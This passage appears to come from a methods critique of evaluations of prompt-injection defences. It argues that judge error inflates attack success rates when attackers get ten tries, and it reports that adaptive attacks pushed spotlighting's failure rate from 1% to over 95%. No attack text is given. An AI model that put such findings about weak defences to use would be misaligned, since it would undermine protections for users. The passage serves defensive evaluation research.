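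When one side gets one try and the other gets ten, the judge's errors affect the comparison even if the same classifier scored everything, contrary to what Bayoumi and colleagues argue. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would raise the ASR of a perfectly safe model from 1% to 9.6% over ten tries. On Llama, the self-reminder's ASR rose by 8.3 points and that of Bayoumi and colleagues' own defence by 7.7, so judge error alone might explain both rises, but it can't explain spotlighting's rise of 24.3 points.

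The strength of the attacker also matters. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection, and raised the ASR from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with an adaptive search. They warn against ranking the twelve defences they tested, because they evaluated each on the benchmarks from its original paper. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model with ten tries, and a stronger attacker might change the order of their defences again.
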